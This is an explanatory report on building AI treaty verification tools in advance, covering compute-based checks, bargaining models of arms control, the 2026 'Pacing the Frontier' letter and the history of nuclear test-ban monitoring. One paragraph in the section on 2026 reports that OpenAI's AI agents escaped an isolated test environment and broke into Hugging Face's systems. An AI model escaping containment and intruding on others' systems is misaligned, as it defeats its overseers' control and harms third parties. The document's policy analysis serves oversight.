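# Building AI verification capacity before there is a treaty

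## What verifying an AI agreement involves, and what building ahead means

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping the rules, usually by being able to detect violations. Nuclear arms control has relied on it for decades. Researchers began proposing ways to verify artificial intelligence (AI) development around 2020, but the leading AI powers have signed no treaty that would put those proposals to use. Some people in the field want governments and companies to build verification capacity anyway, meaning the tools, trained people, data and institutions that make checking possible at short notice. If rival states then agree to limit or slow AI development, they will not have to start from nothing.

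If the United States and China agreed next month to limit how they train their most powerful AI systems, each would want to know that the other was complying, and neither could find out without very intrusive access. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, concluded in August 2026 that governments wanting a reliable deal today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Both are hard to accept, because human inspectors remember what they see, including things unrelated to the agreement, and a shutdown stops harmless work as well as dangerous work. Rules within one country are easier to enforce. IFP thinks a government may be able to enforce them without new technology, because it can threaten its own companies with legal action.

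Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares the problem with a parent checking that a child has brushed its teeth. The parent needs no special tools because the evidence is in plain view. Nuclear-armed states keep secrets, and so do most of the players in AI. Companies fear that competitors will learn their methods, and states fear that rivals will find weak points in their industrial or military systems. A usable verification method has to confirm compliance without exposing these secrets.

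### Why the checking starts with chips

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training creates or changes the model by feeding it data and adjusting the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve, which takes months for the largest models. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to questions or computer code. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers, and AI chips are processors that do many of these calculations at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. The resulting processing power is called compute. Much the same chips can train a model or run it, so a data centre looks similar from outside whichever it is doing.

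Verification usually focuses on compute because it is physical, countable, and made by few firms. Nvidia and a few other companies design most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The equipment is also expensive enough to leave a record of orders and deliveries. According to IFP, a single state-of-the-art server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a system that fills a whole rack can cost over $3 million.

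*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND research institute, considers two other things a verifier could in principle count, electrical power and algorithms. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean prying into activities unconnected with AI. Algorithms and data take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

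The same paper covers only large-scale use of compute, which it defines as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. It excludes consumer hardware and small research projects, which limits the intrusion. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap, because a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Violations also become easier over time as chips get faster and algorithms more efficient. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a given capability indefinitely, but they think it could be used to monitor the newest systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do.

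### The four checks

Locating a data centre doesn't show what it is being used for. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. They started from a scheme of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and put their findings to 18 experts. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, but the division into four is more a logical argument than an empirical result. The argument, which looks sound, is that a state that passes all four checks cannot have used large-scale compute against the rules.

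One party, the verifier, checks the conduct of another, the prover. The prover first declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has used them for. The declaration of use includes model weights, data and training code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore want provers to declare this material through technology that lets the verifier test it but releases only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

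To illustrate the checks, suppose two sides agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute unless the model first passes a test for dangerous biological knowledge. One side declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and reports that in June it used them to train one model and serve another to customers.

The verifier has to establish that the prover produced the declared models and outputs in the way it claims, because the reported training run might be invented to hide a larger one.

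The verifier also has to establish that those models and outputs have the required properties. An honest declaration can still describe a violation, since a prover might report a model that never passed the biological test and hope nobody notices. So the verifier runs the test itself and works out how much compute the training took.

The declared work then has to account for all use of the known data centres. Over a 30-day month, 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 60 million of them, the missing 12 million are enough to run almost 17,000 chips for the whole month, and a few months of that would be large-scale use by Baker and colleagues' definition. Maintenance and idle time could explain the gap, but so could a secret training run.

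These checks cover only the data centres the verifier knows about. The remaining check is that there are no hidden data centres and that no single owner controls a large number of chips scattered over many sites.

A verifier can carry out the checks in parallel, but a prover bent on cheating will cheat where it is least likely to get caught. The overall chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the chance at the weakest check, or min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), where p₁ to p₄ are the chances of detection at the four checks. If three of them are 90% and the chance of detecting hidden data centres is 30%, the verifier has about a 30% chance of catching a careful cheat. Baker and colleagues note that a prover could instead spread small violations over several checks, and they suggest setting a lower threshold for each check to allow for that. The weakest-check problem complicates the choice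 of what to build first, because excellent security inside the chips helps little if the other side can hide a data centre.

Some deals would need less than the full set of checks. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), gives examples of narrower claims that a state or company might want to prove: that certain chips are running inference and not training, that the model in use is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in verification, but the examples are useful. Each is a positive claim about particular machines, which is much easier to check than a promise that nobody is training anything forbidden anywhere. Only that sort of promise requires all four checks at full strength.

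Even with a perfect set of checks, someone would still have to write rules that reduce the danger in question, and someone would have to decide what happens to a state that breaks them.

### What building ahead means

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to carry out the checks, which they think states could eventually use to verify an agreement. Methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers, could give some assurance with little preparation. The technical methods will probably stay open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress.

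Harack is more hopeful about the near term. Many newer AI chips already support confidential computing, a commercial feature that lets a chip process data without exposing it. He thinks this is good enough to begin checking ordinary commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined American or Chinese attempt to break it. He estimates that a more complete system needs a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

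Building ahead means doing those years of work before there is a treaty. It involves three kinds of investment, which require very different degrees of commitment.

Research and prototypes require the least commitment, because if no treaty ever comes, the only loss is the research budget. IFP wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund working prototypes, and it proposes shared testbeds where teams can tamper with verification devices and try to break them.

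Building verification equipment into chips and data centres takes more work. Engineers have to design security features into chips before they are manufactured, or attach monitoring devices to machines already in use, and they have to cover enough chips for the results to be meaningful. IFP itself proposes only a pilot data centre that could run frontier work verifiably at an acceptable cost.

Institutions with trained people need a mandate as well as money. IFP found that no organisation is currently responsible for making sure verification tools can be deployed if governments need them soon. It proposes that a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy take this on, co-led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for evaluating AI.

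A government could make all three investments without signing any agreement, which is much of their political appeal. It would still have to decide how much to spend. Someone who doubts that a treaty will ever come might gladly pay for prototypes but object to refitting the world's data centres.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, meaning that AI systems would develop better AI systems. They see a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They think society may need more time, but that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance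 tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

Many of the most senior researchers signed the letter, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An early copy has 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies (their statements are reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Most employees had not signed. Andrew Trask's rough count, which Mowshowitz also cites, compared the early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and got 9.8% of Anthropic,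 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

The timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, in which its own AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to adjust, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

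The letter does not call for slowing down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball of OpenAI, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, said he did not know whether or when slowing AI would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan how to do it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter's wording was far too soft for the danger it describes.

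The letter is evidence that well-placed people are worried about speed and want an option they do not have, but not that the option can be built. IFP pointed out that the signatories gave no specific justification for their claims, and the Center for American Progress, another American think tank, noted that they did not define the mechanisms for pacing.

What verifiers would have to do depends heavily on how one fills that blank. IFP reads "pacing" as a set of thresholds. If automated AI research crossed one, companies would move compute and staff away from the riskiest work and towards safety research or serving customers. To check such a deal, verifiers would have to tell one use of a chip from another inside a running data centre. A total halt is cruder and easier to check. IFP warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

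By September Amodei had gone further than the letter. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and set out three steps, the last of which is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He made that step conditional on governments taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but asked the United States to pursue coordination with China and keep its export controls.

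Whether building ahead is worth doing depends on whether verification capacity makes deals possible and whether it can be ready in time. Rivals who badly want an agreement may find some way to check it anyway, and rivals who do not want one may ignore the tools. On timing, Harack estimated in April 2026 that a robust system would take a few years, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IFP, expect full automation of AI research by 2028.

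## How ready-made verification widens the range of possible deals

Much of the theory about why deals fail comes from the study of war. War is expensive, so two states that fight would both have done better to agree on the eventual outcome beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from doing so. His reasoning also applies to arms races, and probably to an AI race if both sides think racing wastes money or adds danger. It helps explain how better verification could make a deal possible, and why sometimes it wouldn't.

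### The bargaining range and the commitment problem

Suppose two people have to divide $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

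In Fearon's general version, state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A a and B b, measured as shares of what is at stake. The bargaining range for A's share runs from p − a to p + b. Since both costs are positive, there is room for a deal as long as the states can divide the issue and their leaders aren't risk-seeking.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders fail to agree. The first is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it, so they can miss a deal that exists. The second, which he calls a commitment problem, is that both can see a good deal but cannot trust each other to keep it, because at least one would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority can enforce it.

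He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated encounters don't help, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate later.

A smaller advantage from striking first narrows the range of possible deals but may not eliminate it. If A wins with probability f when it attacks and s when it waits, and A and B would lose a and b by fighting, then a deal can hold if it gives A a share between f − a and s + b. With even odds and losses of 20% on each side, A's share can be anything from 30% to 70%. If attacking raises A's chance of winning to 60% and waiting lowers it to 40%, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. If those chances are 70% and 30%, the range shrinks to a single point, 50%.

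Power can also shift slowly. Fearon argues that a declining state may fight now because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it never expects an attack. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but both sides know the promise will do little to bind it later. A country that expects to fall behind in AI could be in much the same position.

Verification addresses the commitment problem by letting each side detect the other's violations sooner and stop cooperating sooner. If this happens soon enough, neither side gains by cheating, so each has a reason to believe the other's promise.

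In Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), states first bargain over which deal to make and then have to enforce it. He models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. States that expect a long future together have more to lose by cheating, which makes the deal easier to enforce. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, which delays the deal. Good verification might well have both effects, since states have more reason to haggle over a deal they expect to last.

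### Why checking can itself prevent a deal

Secrecy only partly explains arms races, because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse because inspectors learn too much. Someone who visits a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

In their model, one state (the prover) agrees not to arm in exchange for better terms from the other (the verifier). In each period the prover could secretly try to arm, at a cost k and with a chance λ of success. If the attempt succeeds, everyone soon knows, because the prover wants to bargain with its new strength. If it fails, the verifier detects it with probability τ. A deal can deter secret cheating if

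δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the deal saves the two sides compared with the punishment that would follow its collapse, G is what the prover would gain by arming successfully instead of being punished, and δ discounts later payoffs. The left side is the most the prover can lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

If satellites and spies already make τ high enough, the states can make a "closed" deal, in which the prover does not have to let anyone in. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the prover admits inspectors. This raises τ but also reveals secrets, and past a certain point the verifier would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Monitoring in an open deal therefore has a minimum, set by the temptation to cheat, and a maximum, set by how sensitive the exposed secrets are. If the minimum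 exceeds the maximum, no inspection scheme can work.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In their model, a verifier with perfect monitoring would see any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. Their appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

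Coe and Vaynman test the theory on inspections in Iraq, naval and other arms talks between the world wars, and Cold War negotiations. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The evidence comes mostly from what officials said and wrote, and officials who dislike a treaty can always cite the need for secrecy. Coe and Vaynman report that by the late 1980s Soviet leaders thought their military was resisting inspection largely to hide its own incompetence. Governments can evidently fear inspection more than the real danger warrants.

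The trade-off is worst when the banned activity is small and quick, looks like something legal, or happens near other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines arms control for technologies with both military and civilian uses. A missile silo is easy to recognise, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster of chips may serve shoppers, researchers and an intelligence agency. A verifier checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the other state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

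### A worked example

A simple repeated game shows how detection speed and inspection burden interact. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

Every quarter, each of two states either holds back its AI development or races. Each gets R = 3 if both hold back and P = 1 if both race. A state that secretly races while the other holds back gets T = 5. Inspection lowers each side's payoff by c per quarter while the deal lasts, including the effects of disruption and staff time. A payoff next quarter is worth d = 0.9 times the same payoff now. Cheating is detected after L quarters (the detection lag), and then both states race permanently.

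A state that keeps the deal receives R − c every quarter, which is worth (R − c)/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats receives T − c for L quarters and P from then on, which is worth

[(T − c)(1 − dᴸ) + P·dᴸ]/(1 − d)

Restraint holds if keeping the deal is worth at least as much as cheating. That simplifies to

c ≤ (T − P) − (T − R)/dᴸ

If inspection costs 1 per quarter, keeping the deal is worth 20. If cheating takes two quarters to discover, it is worth 15.7, so neither state cheats. If discovery takes four quarters, cheating is worth about 20.3 and the deal collapses. The table gives the highest inspection cost at which neither state cheats, first for the original temptation and then for a stronger one.

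| Detection lag | Tolerable cost per quarter, T = 5 | Tolerable cost per quarter, T = 7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 quarters | 1.53 | 1.06 |
| 4 quarters | 0.95 | no deal |
| 6 quarters | 0.24 | no deal |
| 7 quarters | no deal | no deal |

As the lag approaches zero, the tolerable cost approaches R − P, which is 2 regardless of the temptation payoff T. This corresponds to Coe and Vaynman's surprising result that the size of the temptation is irrelevant when detection is immediate.

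Patience also matters a lot. If d is 0.8 instead of 0.9, a deal with a four-quarter lag fails even at the original temptation. A leader who expects the race to end in a year or two would act like an impatient player, because they would have little future cooperation to lose.

The game is heavily simplified. It treats inspection as a fixed cost, although leaked secrets could also change who wins if the deal fails. The verifier always discovers cheating after exactly L quarters and never raises a false alarm. In practice it might accuse an honest state, and Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make deals harder to sustain, because keeping the rules no longer protects a state from punishment. The two states are identical and their payoffs never change, although a secret lead in AI might become more valuable over time. The game includes no other countries and no negotiation over terms.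 It also omits what happens to the honest side before it discovers the cheating, which is the entire problem the gunslingers face.

### What changes when the tools already exist

The most direct benefit of ready tools is a shorter detection lag. If two states signed an agreement with no equipment in place, they would at first have to rely on satellites, spies and whatever inspections they could tolerate, so cheating could go unnoticed for longer. In the example, cutting the lag from six quarters to two raises the tolerable cost of inspection from 0.24 to 1.53. If automated AI research made a few months of secret work more valuable, T would rise, and a once acceptable lag could become too long.

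Ready-made tools could also make inspections cheaper and expose fewer secrets. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring is free because inspectors cost little compared with armies and wars. They acknowledge that a high enough cost could prevent a deal but suspect that this is rare. It may happen more often with AI, where a clumsy check could idle very expensive chips. The risk of exposing secrets probably matters more than the expense. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators proposed a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. The pass-or-fail checks that Baker and colleagues want would do the same for AI, if they worked and both sides trusted them.

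Some tools could avoid the trade-off altogether. IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. If these methods were good enough, states could make closed deals, as they did for large warships in the 1920s. They are unlikely to be good enough to verify detailed rules about computation, but they could reduce how much a prover has to reveal.

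Better tools also make narrower deals possible, which may be their most important effect. If verifiers can tell only whether machines are running, they can enforce only a halt, which is why IFP warns that "pacing" could end up meaning pausing. If they can also tell what the machines are doing, they can limit just the riskiest automated research. Under IFP's version of pacing, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

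In the worked example, suppose that a halt is worth only 2.5 per quarter to each side, because it also stops useful work, but that a verifier can spot a violation within two quarters. The halt then holds if inspection costs no more than about 0.91. A narrower deal that preserves the useful work is worth 3 per quarter to each side, but without good tools a violation might go unnoticed for seven quarters. In that case the narrower deal cannot hold, and the states must choose between a halt and no deal. If tools cut the lag to two quarters, the narrower deal can hold with inspection costs of up to 1.53, and it leaves both sides better off than the halt. These numbers are as invented as the others, but the mechanism seems right. A government that would never accept a halt might accept the narrower deal.

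Having verification ready also helps states reach a deal while one is politically possible. In a 2026 book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership or social unrest, can create periods in which agreements become possible. In such periods, rivals that had relied on informal understandings tend to make lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The United States and China seem closer to the second group, at least on AI, so they could miss such a period if intensive verification takes years to build.

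AI may shorten these openings further. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) points out that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules. Governments can do some of the groundwork while they are still far from agreeing on limits. IFP proposes that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. But ready tools would remove only the engineering delay. Leaders could still spend the whole opening haggling over terms, which Fearon's later paper gives reason to expect.

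### When a deal would still fail

A state that expects to win the race outright may refuse any check. Suppose that, in the worked example, racing is worth 4 per quarter to the leading state and restraint is still worth 3. The leader would then prefer to race even if inspection were instant and free. Daley describes the same problem in a deal that would only require states to declare large training runs in advance. A trailing state may welcome such a deal because it reduces the chance of surprise, but a leader heading for a lasting monopoly has no reason to give warning.

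The leader in AI may still have reasons to accept a deal. It may be unsure that its lead will last, and Daley thinks agreements on warning are most plausible in that case. The laggard could offer concessions on other issues, which Fearon regards as a normal way to create room for a deal. A leader who fears losing control of its own AI should also value winning less. But these reasons all concern what the leader wants, which better verification tools don't directly change. Daley likewise writes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

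People who work on verification disagree about how far tools might change leaders' minds. Around 40 researchers and representatives of companies and other organisations discussed the question at a workshop in Berkeley, California, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. One argument for optimism was that many people who support racing admit it is reckless but say their rivals would never stop, a concern that verification would address directly. The argument against was that governments currently think the rewards of going faster outweigh the risks, and that simply being able to check compliance is unlikely to change this. The participants reached no clear consensus. Their doubts deserve some weight because they had chosen to spend several days planning such tools.

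Daley himself objects that verification tools can improve one part of verification while making another part worse. A verifier that wants more certainty collects more data, and the extra data reveals more secrets. Shielding the secrets leaves some doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the deal can use to demand more checking. Advances in AI could make this problem worse, because a system that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. The timing of signed statements from chips might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

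In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis helps the verifier reach the floor, the least transparency needed to confirm compliance, but it also lowers the ceiling, the most transparency the prover can safely allow. Daley proposes letting the prover check what the verifier collects, keeps and passes on, so that the verifier learns only whether the prover is complying. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would withstand a determined state.

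This is a good objection to tools that send out a steady stream of detailed data. It has less force against a device that gives a yes or no every few months, although even that might not satisfy a suspicious verifier. The objection also gives engineers a reason to start early, because it is better for them to find a leak in a prototype than for a rival's intelligence agency to find it after the treaty takes effect.

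Detection is also useless if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The worked example assumes that punishment immediately follows discovery. If a verifier found cheating after two quarters and its government then hesitated for a year, the effective lag would be six quarters, and the tolerable cost of inspection would fall from 1.53 to 0.24. Clearer evidence might shorten the delay when officials are unsure what happened, but it would do little when they would rather not know.

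In another article, the National Institute for Public Policy also objects to treating AI as a weapon. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, including compute, talent and energy. It suspects that China would gain by slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up its own progress. Current verification proposals partly answer the objection, because they count chips and check what large clusters are doing. But limiting such a widely useful technology would be expensive, which makes narrow deals easier to justify than crude ones.

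Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* warns that a government that seems too eager for nuclear arms control may invite demands in other disputes, such as the war in Ukraine. Building AI verification equipment could also make a government seem eager for a deal, although a research programme probably looks less eager than a diplomatic offer.

Ready tools are therefore not enough for a deal, and only some deals need them. States can make closed deals by relying on their own intelligence, and if they were frightened enough they might accept mass inspections or shut data centres down. But they need ready tools for a deal that is narrow, quick to start and acceptable to rivals who distrust each other.

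*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), an Oxford report, compares agreements that states could verify today with those they could verify after five years of serious effort. States can already verify that partners are pooling resources for a shared project. They can also verify sharing of chips or of knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse, and five more years would not change that rating. The main difference is in rules about what data centres compute, which the report rates as unverifiable now and verifiable after the five years. The rating for a joint system to detect and respond to AI emergencies moves from "no" to "maybe". Rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be verifiable only to a limited extent, because few militaries would let a rival examine how their weapons work.

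## Verification built before a treaty: the nuclear test ban and other cases

Amodo, which builds AI verification hardware, cites two nuclear programmes as models for its field. Project Vela was an American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, and in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured two nuclear explosions together. Both were part of a decades-long effort to limit nuclear tests. Because the tools and the political will often came at different times, that effort is useful for judging how much difference the tools made.

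### Project Vela

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a test ban in 1958. Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect, but a deep underground explosion left only seismic waves as evidence, and earthquakes produce those too. When experts from both sides met in Geneva that July, they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty).

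In March 1959 a White House panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year to improve seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel also recommended another $12 million a year for two years for experimental explosions. The Defense Department started Vela that September through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now called DARPA).

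In May 1960 the President announced a major expansion of the programme to support the negotiations, aiming for a marked improvement within two years. Spending on the underground part rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million (roughly $700 million today) in the next, according to *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961). By the end of the decade the government had spent $202 million, in unadjusted dollars, on seismology for test monitoring, according to *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (National Research Council, 1997).

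Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 seismograph stations that recorded in a standard format, most of them outside the United States. By 1962 researchers had found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above the size that mattered to negotiators, not 100 as they had thought, and that instruments in deep boreholes could pick up signals five to ten times more clearly. These results gave the US government enough confidence to propose a new draft treaty with looser demands.

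Telling explosions from earthquakes took longer. The experts of 1958 had relied on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. But background noise often hid the first movement.

The method that worked compares waves that pass through the deep Earth with waves that spread along its surface. Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong deep waves. One underground nuclear explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while a comparable earthquake would have had about 6.1. The scale is logarithmic, so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times smaller. With data from the new network, seismologists could classify about 90% of larger events as earthquakes because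 they were too deep or too far out to sea to be explosions. They could sort the rest by comparing the two kinds of wave.

By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963. But the 1963 treaty had already left out underground tests, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. The Vela satellites, which were designed to detect explosions above ground, were better timed. *Fifty Years of Space-Based Treaty Verification* (Cowing, 2013) dates the first launch to October 1963, the month the treaty took effect.

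Richards and Zavales think that the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a comprehensive ban in 1963, when the leaders on both sides apparently wanted one. The US Senate might well have rejected the treaty anyway. The perception was partly wrong. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. The true number was about zero. In 1958 the Geneva experts recommended a network that would have been about ten times more sensitive than the US government said it needed in 1963, but nobody built it. Negotiators had too few measurements to know how good their instruments already were, and a few more years of research might have supplied enough without a full network.

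Research also gave opponents of a ban new arguments. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a tester could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The Soviet delegates were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways of cheating. Digging such a cavity proved difficult, though the negotiators of 1963 did not yet know this. In 1962 an American team planned one for a small test explosion, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the team had spent more than that and had not begun construction.

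### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1973 two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left a meeting of seismologists in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete, and they wanted a standing group with a political mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, in July 1976. Console (2025), a member of the group, describes its work in *The GSE Story*. The group was to design an international monitoring system but had no power to negotiate a treaty. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War, which probably helped, because in 1959 Soviet delegates had refused to consider American seismic data from instruments that the two sides had not agreed on.

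The group divided the data into two levels. A Level I report summarised a signal in a few numbers, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II data was the recording itself, which was far larger and which countries would send only on request. This arrangement suited the technology of the 1970s, when stations sent reports by telex at about 80 bits per second over the lines that carried weather data.

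In the group's first global test, in 1984, countries exchanged mostly summaries. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged recordings, and up to four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. The third test began in January 1995 with a prototype of a single international data centre, and more than 50 countries took part.

Governments paid for their own experts and stations. The prototype centre grew out of a computing facility that ARPA had funded. American support was unsteady, and ARPA's budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $18 million by 1982.

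Negotiations on a comprehensive treaty opened in January 1994. According to the Acronym Institute, the mandate required negotiators to take account of the group's work. They agreed on a text in 1996. The treaty's seismic network has 50 main stations that send data continuously and 120 others that send it on request, much like the network in the group's third test. That test continued until 2000, and its engineers had passed all their software to the treaty's data centre in Vienna by early 2002.

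The nuclear test ban is the clearest case of verification built before a treaty. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), by the British verification nonprofit VERTIC, notes that governments created the Group of Scientific Experts when they had little or no desire for a comprehensive treaty. It cites the conclusion of Dahlman, who chaired the group for many years, that scientists can do preparatory work without any commitment to negotiate. Both had reasons to stress the group's importance, since Dahlman had led it and VERTIC was exploring a similar one for nuclear disarmament. Still, the negotiators of 1994 had an experimental system to work from, and without one they would probably have needed more time or settled for weaker monitoring.

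### Measuring explosions together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions.

Much of the difficulty comes from the rock, because an explosion of a given size produces stronger distant signals at some sites than at others. For one kind of rock at the American site in Nevada, Richards and Zavales cite the formula m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the explosive power in kilotons. For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, they cite m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y. By these formulas, a Soviet explosion of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would estimate about 470 kilotons and suspect a gross violation.

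Private scientists got access to the area around Semipalatinsk before the American government did. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations there. A leading Soviet scientist said that Moscow had approved the project to convince sceptics that monitoring devices inside the country could verify a test ban, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The Americans installed their first instruments that July, only about six weeks after the agreement, because the instruments already existed and Moscow wanted them there. Amramina and Pilipenko, in a Russian history of the project, see it as evidence that private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot.

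The two governments then ran their own experiment. Specialists from their weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987, and the leaders approved the Joint Verification Experiment at a summit that December. Each side measured one explosion in Nevada, on 17 August 1988, and one at Semipalatinsk, on 14 September. The United States favoured CORRTEX, a method that determines the size of an explosion from how fast its shock wave crushes a cable buried close to the bomb. The Soviet government had earlier objected that such close access might allow spying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

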